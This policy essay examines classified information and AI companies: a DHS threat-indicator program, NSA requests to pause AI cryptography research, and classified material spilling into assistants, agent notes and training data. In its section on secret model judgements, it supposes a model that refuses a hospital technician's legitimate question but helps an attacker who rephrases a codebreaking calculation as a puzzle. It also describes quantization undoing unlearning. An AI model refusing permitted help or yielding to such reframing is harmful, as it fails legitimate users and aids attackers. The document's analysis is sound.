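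The audit came about a year after DHS began expanding the program, so early problems may explain some of the delay. But the program never attracted many providers, and CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) lists three: AT&T, Lumen and Viasat. By then any US-based organisation could sign up, so the eligibility rules were not limiting demand. The inspector general had warned that without more customers, providers might lack a financial incentive to take part.

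The indicators were also disappointing. In 2014 DHS was sending providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider told the inspector general that most were unclassified and available elsewhere, and that some were redundant. This was one provider's opinion, but DHS could not refute it because its analysts could not check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the program.

A later DHS OIG audit, *Biennial Report on DHS' Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017), counted 2,290 classified indicators that DHS shared with the private sector between October 2015 and April 2017, about 28 a week. DHS's unclassified program, Automated Indicator Sharing, issued 513,639 indicators in its first 15 months, more than 200 times as many.

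A few classified indicators could still be more useful than half a million public ones if they stopped the most dangerous attacks. DHS does not appear to have published the number of attacks that the classified indicators stopped and ordinary security products would have missed, which is the figure a customer would most want.

### Whether the program still exists

The program's status in 2026 is unclear. CISA has moved its web entry for the program's privacy assessment, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, to an archive of outdated material, but does not appear to have announced that the program has closed. Lumen was still offering the service in May 2025 on its sales page, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*.

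Funding for Enhanced Cybersecurity Services may be running out. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence communications, reports that the fiscal 2027 budget proposal would give no operations funding to the National Cybersecurity Protection System, where DHS kept the program's data. An AI company that wants the service should ask a provider whether it still receives classified indicators, and how many.

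CISA has already retired a similar filter for federal agencies. According to CISA's *EINSTEIN*, the filter used classified information to block traffic and stopped "many of the most significant cybersecurity threats". CISA's *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024) dates the filter's final shutdown to December 2023. Its replacement, Protective DNS, added coverage for laptops and phones outside the office, so CISA may have made the change because of remote work, regardless of how useful it found the classified indicators.

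### Briefings that come late and go no further

A filter can't act on a warning such as "this foreign service is recruiting your maintenance contractors", so somebody at the company has to hear it and decide what to do. In 2017, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of senior executives and state and local officials who advise the president, studied how well this worked. A draft of its study, *National Infrastructure Advisory Council Report on Cybersecurity*, found that too few of the right people at private companies had clearances at the right level. The council released the final version that September as *Securing Cyber Assets* (2017).

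Clearances could take more than a year, and people who changed jobs often had to start again. People with clearances might be over an hour from the nearest SCIF or have to fly to Washington for a briefing. The council wanted each of the most critical companies to have at least two cleared people who could reach a SCIF within an hour of a major incident.

The council relied on interviews and earlier studies, and some of its members ran companies that wanted better access. But the inspector general's figures support its complaint. In May 2017, private-sector staff in DHS's sharing programs held 1,631 active clearances. At two per company, that would cover about 815 companies across all 16 sectors, and the real number was probably lower because the network providers needed cleared staff too.

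More clearances would solve only part of the problem. A power company's chief executive might learn in a classified briefing that hackers can get into one brand of control software. The executive would not be allowed to name the brand to the uncleared operators, and may not know the company's systems well enough to give them useful instructions without naming it. A cleared engineer would at least know which details to ask the government to release.

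The council also found that businesses able to act on a warning immediately were "often some of the last to know". Intelligence agencies could declassify the useful parts but often had no clear mission to do so. DHS had that mission but often did not own the information, so it had to ask another agency. The council suggested placing cleared company staff inside government intelligence centres, as Kansas had done, to help decide what to declassify first. An AI company would have to give up an engineer who knows its systems well, but she could tell analysts which part of a report her colleagues needed.

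Long delays were still happening six years later. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) cites a nonfederal organisation that the FBI briefed on a threat about five months after the threat was discovered. Five months may not be typical, but HSToday notes that GAO also listed limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a broader challenge. A thief with access to an AI company's servers could copy a model long before a briefing that late.

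### How a block can expose its source

Intelligence agencies have a good reason to be slow to share classified indicators, because blocking an indicator can reveal how it was obtained. Suppose a hacking group registers ten domains, uses nine in attacks, and mentions the tenth only in a private planning chat. If the group finds some American companies blocking the tenth, it knows somebody has been reading the chat. It can then move its planning elsewhere, and the United States loses a source that might have revealed future attacks. Blocking one of the other nine would reveal much less, since any victim could have discovered and reported it.

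The group can test for this by infecting one computer at a company that buys the protected service and another at a company that doesn't. If only the first loses contact, the group has reason to suspect that the government supplied the information. Sinkholing doesn't hide the block, because the group notices that the infected computer has stopped contacting it.

DHS's security requirements for providers were meant to protect the government's "sources and methods", but attackers can still notice when a domain on the secret list is blocked. The government can make a block less revealing by waiting until someone finds the same domain independently, but companies remain open to an attack it already knows about in the meantime. DHS used unclassified references for its indicators whenever possible, which would give an attacker another explanation for the block.

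Another option is to alert the company without blocking anything. Its security team can then take the infected computer offline during a routine update, so that the attacker has an innocent explanation for losing access. This works while the attacker is still exploring the network, but the company can't wait for the next update if the attacker is already copying model weights.

An agency may also decide not to warn the company at all. If it is reading a foreign service's plans against several AI companies, it might let one minor break-in go ahead to protect the source. That choice could be right for the country but bad for the company, which would have no way of knowing the agency had made it.

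Congress was aware of part of this problem. A federal law, reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), called for an assessment of how valuable classified indicators were for protecting federal agencies. The assessment was also to cover whether agencies could still protect sensitive indicators after sharing them through unclassified channels for use in commercial security products.

### Are sanitised indicators enough?

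A company can usually block a hostile domain without knowing how the government found it, so the government could remove any mention of its source and quickly release the domain name to every company. In 2014 the provider complained that most of the indicators it received through the classified program were available elsewhere, which supports this approach.

In 2016, one federal agency received 11,447 indicators through DHS's unclassified program and found that only two or three were malicious and related to cyber incidents. Other recipients complained of false positives and repeats, and often could not tell whether DHS wanted them to act. When analysts declassified an indicator, the background could remain secret, so recipients might have only an address and no way to judge how serious the threat was.

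Removing secrets probably caused only some of the lack of context, because many of the indicators were never classified and DHS was putting speed and volume ahead of detail. A smaller unclassified program, in which analysts reviewed companies' reports and asked the companies for more information, provided better context. Good sanitised warnings therefore seem possible, but they take more of an analyst's time.

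A delay of several months is more likely to come from deciding whether to release the information than from processing it, and better software would not help much with that decision. In 2017 DHS had no automatic way to move indicators from its classified system to its unclassified one, and an analyst said that reviewing a single indicator could take up to an hour. Even at that rate, one person could have reviewed all 2,290 classified indicators in a little over a working year.

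Sanitised indicators are probably enough for most attacks, especially those several victims have already seen. They are least useful when an attack is known from only one secret source, because releasing even the domain name alone could expose that source. A classified filter or a cleared employee is most useful in those cases.

Companies can't count on the unclassified program either. In September 2025 the inspector general reported that CISA had not finalized a plan to continue it after the 2015 law behind it expired (DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025)).

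### What an AI company could put in a sealed device

If the classified service still exists, an AI company could use it without clearing anyone. It would help most with phishing emails and malware on office computers. It would help less against a thief who copies model weights to a newly rented server, because nobody would have had a chance to add the server's address to the list of indicators.

The company would also need a way to handle mistaken blocks. If the filter blocks a site that engineers download software from, neither they nor the company's security team can look up the reason. They have to ask the provider's cleared staff, who may be able to remove the block but not explain it. A blocked download could hold up a training run, so before signing up, the company should find out how quickly the provider handles these requests.

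A sealed device works well when it only has to make a narrow check, such as whether a domain is on a list. An AI company could do something similar with its hardware. A cleared inspector might compare the serial numbers of incoming chips with a secret list of shipments that a foreign service had tampered with, then tell the company which boxes to send back, without warehouse staff needing to know why. But the supplier would see which boxes came back, and if it was working with the foreign service, it could tell the service which shipments the government knew about.

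Rules about choosing suppliers are harder to keep secret because buyers, engineers and repair technicians all have to apply them. Suppose the government learns that one supplier's power controllers are unsafe, and a company has them in 8,000 of its 50,000 servers. At $500 each, replacing them would cost $4 million. If the government refuses to name the supplier, the company could replace the controllers in every server for $25 million. Replacing them all would protect the source better, since no supplier could tell whose controllers had prompted the change. But engineers who don't know the reason might see 50,000 replacements as a waste of time and put them off.

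Network rules weaken in a similar way. A cleared employee might tell her colleagues never to connect the servers that store model weights to the system that monitors the building's cooling, because she has read about an attack that crosses between them. Six months later, an engineer who has never heard of the attack wants temperature readings to investigate a fault, and adds a connection meant to be temporary. A sealed device could block known hostile traffic on that connection, but the engineer would still not know that adding it was a bad idea.

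Rules about staff access depend even more on people's judgement. Guards told only that "cooling contractors may not enter the server hall alone" may still let in an unaccompanied electrician. If the company adds that a visitor could plug a device into a server, the guards can see that the electrician poses the same risk. This explanation is true and reveals nothing about the source. The cleared employee should ask the government to approve a general reason along with the rule, so that her colleagues can apply the rule to cases she did not foresee.

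## The NSA's limits on AI cryptography research

Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, the government passed its secrets to companies. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI made discoveries of their own that the government wanted to keep quiet. While testing unreleased models, they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked the companies to pause this research and drafted rules that could restrict it to people with security clearances.

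Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, works because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but would take far too long to be practical to recover them from the product. A mathematical shortcut for recovering the primes would weaken every system that uses RSA, and the only real remedy would be to replace RSA. The replacements use different mathematics and are called post-quantum cryptography because they are designed to withstand quantum computers.

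### Who has confirmed what

The companies and the government have both confirmed the discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the official post-quantum standards were unaffected. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

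The NSA had already announced in a press release on 2 December that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said the same day that his company had been briefed and could not yet share all the details. He advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, both common methods.

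The evidence for a pause comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that, according to the New York Times, the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

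On 6 December Reuters went further, citing two unnamed people in a story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It reported that all three companies had paused their research at the NSA's request. Google's came to a near standstill in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA had also shown the companies draft rules that could require clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users could do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

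The NSA responded two days later that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to Lotz. But DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its statement is compatible with a pause, since an official could hold up one field of research and still believe that the technology as a whole was not slowing down.

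OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closest to confirming the reports on the record. He said on a podcast that the government would have strong opinions about where and how the work happens, and that it had "correctly" decided that "who sees what when" was its decision. Some kind of pause is likely, because several news organisations have reported one, although they may have spoken to the same people. The evidence for the draft clearance rule is weaker.

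### How a company's own discovery becomes secret

When the government shares a secret with a company, the company knows from the start who may see it, whereas a discovery by its own researchers begins on ordinary computers, among unvetted colleagues. If the government then restricts the discovery, the people who understand it best may lose the right to work on it. One of Reuters' sources said this could happen to some non-American cryptographers.

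The government may not be able to classify such a discovery. As with model weights, the NISPOM gives it no general power over work a company did without government secrets, and the exception for nuclear data does not cover codebreaking mathematics.

Talking to the NSA could limit what a company can publish about its own research. Suppose a cleared researcher describes her method, and an NSA mathematician tells her about a secret technique that makes it ten times faster. Her original notes still belong to the company, but anything she writes that uses the technique contains the government's secret. She may also find it hard to continue the original work without using what she now knows. To keep its research publishable, the company could have one group talk to the NSA and another continue the work without hearing the answers, but the second group might spend months on a problem the agency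 solved long ago.

The government has other tools. It could put the research under a classified contract, if the company agreed. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did in June with two of Anthropic's models. The government can also order secrecy for a patent application. It did this in 1978 when George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied to patent an encryption device, but it dropped the order after he protested publicly.

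A company may agree to keep a discovery secret. IBM's researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and used it to strengthen the cipher that became the US government standard. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990. The secret lasted about 16 years without a clearance rule for the whole field, but few people outside government were looking for the technique.

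### What a clearance rule would require of a team

The draft rules are not public, so this example is an inference from the existing rules for cleared programs. If eight researchers on a team of 20 were not US citizens, those eight would have to leave the project unless the government made exceptions. If two of the 12 citizens already held suitable clearances, they could continue while the other ten waited for theirs.

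A first Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days for contractors, so an application made on 7 December 2026 would succeed around 7 August 2027 at that pace. The company would also need either a classified contract to justify the applications or a change in the rules. The NSA treats much of its own codebreaking as sensitive compartmented information, so the team would probably need a SCIF too. Borrowing space at an NSA site would be much quicker than building a SCIF.

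Providing enough computing power is harder than providing a secure room. If breaking encryption takes a great deal of it, as the companies reportedly believe, a few terminals in a SCIF will not be enough. The company could copy its unreleased model to a classified cloud, if the cloud had enough chips and the company accepted having another copy of its most valuable asset outside its own systems. Or it could isolate part of its own data centre and seek government approval to run classified work there.

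A third option is to break the problem into harmless-looking pieces, solve them on ordinary servers and combine the answers in the secure room. But the pieces might reveal the method, because someone who saw the team run 50,000 calculations about one unusual family of equations would have a good idea where to look for it.

The company would also have to separate this work from its other work. The team's code might sit in the same library as tools for proving theorems, and the logs might contain a model's step-by-step account of an attack. Uncleared engineers who maintain the library or the logging system could no longer have unrestricted access to those files. Someone with a clearance would have to decide which files to move, and both sides could need the same general tool. If the company had already trained a newer model on those logs, that model might be able to reproduce the attack, and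 moving the files would not remove that ability.

Any boundary would be hard to draw. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated to that research. So whether cryptography research is too sensitive to publish can depend on the result, which researchers don't know when they start. A mathematician who asks a model about prime numbers may start with pure research and end up codebreaking. Under a clearance rule, she would need to know when to stop and whom to notify without being told what secret she was approaching.

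Fewer people could check the results, too. A computer can verify a formal proof, but somebody still has to judge whether the attack would work on real systems. An outside specialist might notice that the attack needs more memory than any existing machine has. If only the company's cleared staff and the NSA may read the research, they could miss this, and the government might order an expensive, unnecessary emergency replacement of the encryption. NSA mathematicians are probably among the best reviewers in the world, but they cannot know every specialist's field.

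### Time to replace weak encryption

A stolen cryptographic attack could be very valuable and very easy to carry. A model's weights fill many disks, while a mathematical shortcut might fit on a few pages or in someone's memory. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Limiting how many people know the method, and vetting them, is a sensible response to this particular risk.

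A delay also gives everybody else time to replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and makers of industrial equipment have older systems and less money, so many will take longer. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Keeping the attack secret can protect the messages they have already recorded for as long as the secret lasts, which new encryption cannot do.

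Defenders can act without knowing the method. Prince's advice is in effect a sanitised version of the secret. An engineer at a bank can find every system that uses RSA and replace it without learning what is wrong with RSA. She is somewhat less able to set priorities, however. If the weakness mattered much more for digital signatures than for stored messages, for example, she wouldn't know to replace the signatures first.

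How much time a pause gains depends on how far behind other countries are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects China's models to take about 12 months to make the same discoveries, and quotes the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter's estimate of six to nine months. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind. Counting from October, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, Chinese developers would reach the same point in January 2027 on the shortest estimate, between April and July on Carter's, and in October on Mowshowitz's. The two companies' own systems would be safe in time only on the longer estimates, and much of the world's equipment might not be safe in time on any of them.

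These dates assume that Chinese developers put similar effort into cryptography. They have more reason to do so now that the NSA has announced that there is something to find.

### Mathematics that others can find

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the rules would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The history of RSA partly supports him. A mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, secretly worked out a version of it in 1973, and three researchers at MIT invented it independently four years later. AI will probably shorten the gap between secret discovery and public rediscovery.

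Mowshowitz replies that governments have in practice restricted mathematics of this kind for decades. He is right that a restriction can delay a discovery, especially while only a few companies have the models and computing power to make it. But as models improve and get cheaper, more people will be able to repeat the work. Mowshowitz also notes that the companies have put little effort into breaking encryption compared with advancing AI in general. A clearance rule for cryptographers would do limited good if the model's weights remained poorly protected, because a spy who stole them might be able to reproduce the attack.

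The pause also keeps American companies from learning which system is likely to fail next, and a foreign intelligence service that finds out has no reason to warn them. Designing new encryption requires people to attack it, as Altman, who supports government control, points out. He adds that the attacks may also work on older methods. A ban on finding weaknesses could therefore delay work on the replacements.

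Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts closer coordination with the security agencies and caution about disclosing discoveries, but opposes slowing the discoveries (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that modern encryption is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it and reviewing each other's work. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many people without that interest agree with her. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts have insisted that research controls would harm national security.

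A clearance rule would also push out foreign researchers who already know the secret. A British cryptographer who helped make the discovery would still know it after the company removed her from the project. She might take a university job at home and continue the work there, where the American rule would not apply. The company would lose her help, and the risk of a leak would remain. Letting her continue under close supervision could be safer, at least until the vulnerable systems are no longer in use.

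The first-look proposal raises a different worry. The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it could learn of a weakness and delay a public warning to exploit it. It seems to have done the opposite in this case, as VandeHei reports that it issued its December warning sooner than even the companies anticipated. That is somewhat reassuring about this decision, but the agency might still delay a warning about a future weakness if it were more useful to the agency and less urgent for everyone else.

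The United States has tried broader controls before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers could break arms-export rules, but researchers presented their work anyway. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption, but eventually dropped most of the controls. Those disputes were mainly about tools that protect messages, which businesses needed to use and wanted to sell. An attack on existing encryption has fewer legitimate customers, so the government has a better case for restricting it temporarily.

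A short pause with a fixed end date looks easier to defend than a permanent clearance rule for the field. A small team could keep looking for weaknesses during the pause, which is roughly what the NSA requested, according to the Times. The government could tie the end date to progress in replacing vulnerable systems, and review it early if a foreign laboratory publishes a similar result.

### Secret judgements about unreleased models

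The NSA's role goes beyond cryptography. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key part in the government's voluntary program for testing models. Its deputy director would not name the participating companies. VandeHei reports, without naming his sources, that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

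Engineers can do little with a rejection if the reason is classified. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can weaken a particular cipher, but tells the company only that the model is too good at codebreaking. The engineers train the model to refuse questions about attacking encryption. It now refuses to help a hospital technician find out which of her systems are vulnerable, but still helps an attacker who describes the calculation for weakening the cipher as a puzzle about number patterns. The model is less useful, and the engineers may not learn that the problem remains until the NSA rejects the model again.

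A cleared engineer could read the test results, but she would have the same trouble telling colleagues what to change that Anthropic's staff had with the nuclear indicators. Cryptography offers a better way around this, because researchers have publicly broken many old ciphers. The company could build an unclassified test from those ciphers and from modern ones with deliberately short keys, and the NSA could confirm in secret whether models that do well on it also do well on the real problem. If they do, uncleared engineers could measure most of their progress themselves and return to the agency only for the final check.

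## Spillage: sensitive information in systems not approved for it

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of CISA, put government contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported on 27 January 2026. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises Politico's report. Spillage in the strict sense involves classified information, so this was a lesser incident, but a DISA training aid uses the word more broadly, for protected information that moves to a less protected place.

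DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May. DHS officials told Politico that security sensors detected the uploads in August and issued several alerts in the first week. CISA replied that he had permission, that his use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July. The dates conflict unless the alerts came weeks after the uploads.

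Senior DHS officials reviewed the files with Gottumukkala and assessed the possible harm, but their conclusions are not public. In a 5 February letter, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested the documents and the review's findings, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. By the end of the month, DHS had moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). He had been in other disputes at the agency, so the uploads may not have been the reason for the move.

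A document can be acceptable in one version of a product but not in another. Fortune (2026) reports that service members may put controlled unclassified information into a military version of ChatGPT, which keeps the data in its own environment and does not use it for training. Neither version is approved for classified information.

### What the rules require after a spill

The *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) sets out the government's basic rules for a classified spill. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Anyone who suspects a spill must report it, and the agency that owns the information and the local security staff must hear of it immediately. Security staff make a quick preliminary inquiry and, if it suggests a spill, isolate the information. A team then works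 out what spilled, how it travelled, where it is now and who had access. The team must also ask whether the information was properly classified and whether further inquiry would make the damage worse.

Cleanup ranges from ordinary deletion to wiping a disk to giving up the equipment. Staff can also relabel the equipment as classified and move it to an approved place. The choice depends on how sensitive the information is, what its owner wants, what the cleanup would cost and how well it would work. If someone may have seen the information without permission, the government assesses the damage to national security. It can also refer the case to prosecutors, or to counterintelligence if a foreign service may be involved.

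Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the part of the NISPOM that covers incidents, a cleared company must look into any suspected loss or compromise and promptly report any it confirms. It must later send a final report that names the person mainly responsible and describes what the company has done to prevent a repeat. Security staff also debrief uncleared people who saw the information, and usually ask them to sign a promise not to pass it on.

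The CNSS instruction also covers private systems, but it applies only "to the extent practical" if the owner has no contract with the government. Even an AI company with no cleared program or government contract could have a spill, because any official can type a secret into its public chatbot. The government would then depend largely on the company's cooperation.

Spilled information can stay exposed for a long time. C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* quotes an inspector general's report on classified information that reached a commercial cloud and a webmail server and remained there unprotected for almost two years. Computers also make copies the user never sees. *How to Manage a Contamination*, a set of training slides from the era of floppy disks, gives the example of a cleared employee who saves a classified file to a floppy. The computer makes a temporary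 copy on its unapproved internal drive and then deletes it, but deletion normally leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it.

### One sentence typed into an assistant

An AI company's systems make many more copies of data than a desktop computer does. Suppose a cleared security engineer learns in a classified briefing that a foreign service has stolen the key one supplier uses to sign its firmware, the built-in software that starts a server. The next day she asks the company's internal AI assistant which servers accept that supplier's updates, and adds that someone may be able to forge those updates. She copies no text and uses no code name, but her paraphrase is still classified, and the assistant runs on ordinary cloud servers. A filter that looks for classification markings would miss her message, and she doesn't realise her mistake until five weeks later.

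The chat logs hold her question and the assistant's reply, which repeats the secret. Other copies may exist for debugging and safety monitoring. Security staff have to lock the conversation, save one copy on approved equipment as evidence, delete the others and list everyone who opened them. They have to search for her user name and the time of the conversation, because typing the supplier's name and "forged updates" into the ordinary log search would be a second spill.

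She had shared the chat with two colleagues, so the company's search tool indexed it. The index contains the text and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Deleting the original chat may leave both in place. Somebody with the right tools can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its embedding, so staff need to remove the embedding as well as the text.

The company backs up its systems every night, so 35 backups now contain the conversation. Many companies make their backups impossible to edit, to stop hackers from destroying them, so staff can't remove a single chat. They could destroy all 35 backups and go without any for a while, or lock them and wait for them to expire. CNSS generally lets agencies postpone cleaning equipment in their own space, but a company would need the government's agreement to postpone cleaning rented cloud storage. The cloud provider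 is also unlikely to hand over a disk that holds other customers' data.

The assistant keeps notes for later tasks, and wrote one saying that this supplier's updates may be forged. Other AI agents read the note. One explained the problem in a repair ticket, and another described it in a comment in the company's code, and engineers then downloaded that code to their laptops. None of these copies uses her original words. To trace them, the company needs records of which agents read the note and what each wrote afterwards. Without those records, somebody would have to review five weeks of work by every agent that could have seen it.

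A product team had also collected 2,000 real questions to test the next version of the assistant, and sent them to an outside firm for grading. A contractor abroad read hers. The company has to get the question back, but asking him to delete only that one would tell him which of the 2,000 contained a secret, so it would do better to recall the whole batch. The team must then remove the question from every copy of the test and delete the answers that models gave to it.

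The company trains new models on its employees' chats. If a chat contains a secret, staff can delete that chat from each copy of the dataset before training starts. Once training has started, the secret may be in the model's weights.

### Why weights are the hardest to clean

Sensitive information is harder to delete from a trained model than from a database, where engineers know which entry to remove. Training makes small changes to billions of numbers, each of which contributes to many different answers, so the model has no single entry to delete. The model may not have learned the information at all, especially if it appeared only once in the training data, but this is difficult to prove. A cleared employee could question the model in a secure environment for a week without finding the information, and a differently worded question might still reveal it.

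Machine unlearning trains a model further so that it stops producing particular information, but it often hides the information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took models that had undergone unlearning and compressed them by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% afterward. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid most of the change.

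Keeping information out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats before training their models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But this method requires knowing what to filter out, and an uncleared engineer can't filter for secrets she doesn't know about.

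Unlearning a secret is also awkward in practice because engineers usually need examples of what the model should forget, and here the examples would be classified. Cleared staff would have to move the weights to an approved network and do the work there. The stricter CNSS options call for making the information "unrecoverable", which current unlearning methods can't guarantee.

The more reliable remedy is to discard the model and go back to a version from before the spill. If the company had used the chats only in a final ten-day stage of training that cost $3 million, it could repeat that stage without them, but if it had used them from the start of a $200 million training run, it would have to repeat the whole run. Either way, it would have to check any other models it had trained on the first model's answers. Relabelling the weights as classified would avoid retraining, but the company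 could no longer offer the model to the public.

The government might accept much less for one sentence that the model probably didn't memorise. The 2008 instruction doesn't mention model weights, so a company should ask its overseeing agency in advance what it would require. The company can avoid most of the problem by not training on cleared employees' chats. If 50 of its 5,000 employees had clearances, that would exclude about 1% of the chats.

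### Leaked documents in training data

AI companies also collect classified information by accident, because the web text they train on includes leaked documents that are still classified. A procedure from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) prohibits its staff and contractors from deliberately opening classified information on an unclassified system unless they have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement, a need-to-know and the right training. The procedure doesn't apply to AI companies, but the NISPOM requires cleared companies to report downloads of such material.

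An uncleared researcher who finds a leaked cable in the training data can read it and discuss whether the model has memorised it, but a cleared colleague may have to stop reading and report it. Under an older DoD manual, Pentagon staff must neither confirm nor deny that information in the media is classified. If a company's cleared staff follow the same practice, they can't mark the genuine secrets in the data for removal, because doing so would confirm which leaks were real.

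The company could instead exclude well-known leak sites and documents with classification markings. Uncleared engineers can do this without asking anyone whether a document is genuine. The filter would also remove declassified historical documents and some spy fiction, and it would miss newspaper articles that paraphrase the leaks. It would still make the model less likely to recite a classified document to a cleared employee who asked an innocent question.

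### Unclassified facts that become secret together

Under the executive order on classified information, the government can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone. DISA warns staff to watch for this in its training aid. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says an adversary could similarly work out something sensitive from several harmless declassified documents.

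An AI assistant with access to a company's files can cause spillage by accident when it combines details from different files. For example, calendars might show four cleared engineers flying to the same small airport, a purchase order might show a large delivery of chips to an unnamed customer, and a letter from an electricity company might give the date of a new connection. If a manager asks why the chips are late, the assistant might explain that the company's classified data centre near that airport won't have power until March. If the Pentagon has classified the location, that answer may be classified too, even though nobody gave the assistant classified information.

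A security officer who checked the calendars, the order and the letter one at a time could reasonably approve all of them. Without the general assistant, an employee would have needed access to three systems and a reason to compare them. The simplest precaution is to deny the assistant access to a cleared program's travel, purchasing and building records, though some staff would then have to do more work by hand. The government could also tell the company which combinations to avoid, but a detailed list would give clues to the secret, so the company might have to restrict it to the cleared cadre.

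### Models that learn from classified data

Some models will be built to contain classified information. In 2024, Microsoft deployed a model isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies, according to Fortune (2024). The Pentagon now wants companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified data, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. Until now, these companies' models could read classified documents to answer questions but were not trained on them.

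The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon plans to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. AFCEA has published a description of a similar process, in which a model learns military language from unclassified text before training on classified libraries.

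Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that people could receive secrets they weren't cleared for if the whole department shared one model. An ordinary classified system can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, but a trained model mixes what it learned from all the files it was trained on, so the system can't easily switch off the parts that came from one compartment.

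The Pentagon could train a separate model for each combination of access, but five compartments allow 32 combinations and ten allow 1,024. Many combinations would have no users, but even a few dozen models would be a lot to test and update. It would be simpler to keep the secrets out of the weights and have the system look up only the files each user is allowed to read. This loses some of the benefit of training, because a model that looks up a few reports can't learn patterns from thousands of them. Training on classified data therefore makes most sense for a narrow task whose users all have the same access, such as recognising ships in one set of radar images.

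Most of the company's engineers couldn't inspect the finished model, just as they couldn't inspect a classifier retrained on the Pentagon's requests. Copying the model to the wrong network could also spill everything it had memorised, which could be far worse than one careless chat message.

### Saying less than the rules allow

A cleared employee can lose her clearance, and perhaps her job, for saying too much, but probably nobody will notice if she says too little. Suppose the government has approved the instruction "stop accepting this supplier's updates", and a colleague asks whether it applies to spare servers in the warehouse. She could safely say yes, but nobody approved that answer, so she says she can't discuss it. A month later, the colleague installs the spares with updates switched on.

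There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, partly because people who stay silent leave no record of it. Officials with the authority to classify information do tend to be too cautious. Lawrence reports that an August notice about a new classification system described frequent over-classification and high error rates. An engineer without classification authority has even more reason to be cautious.

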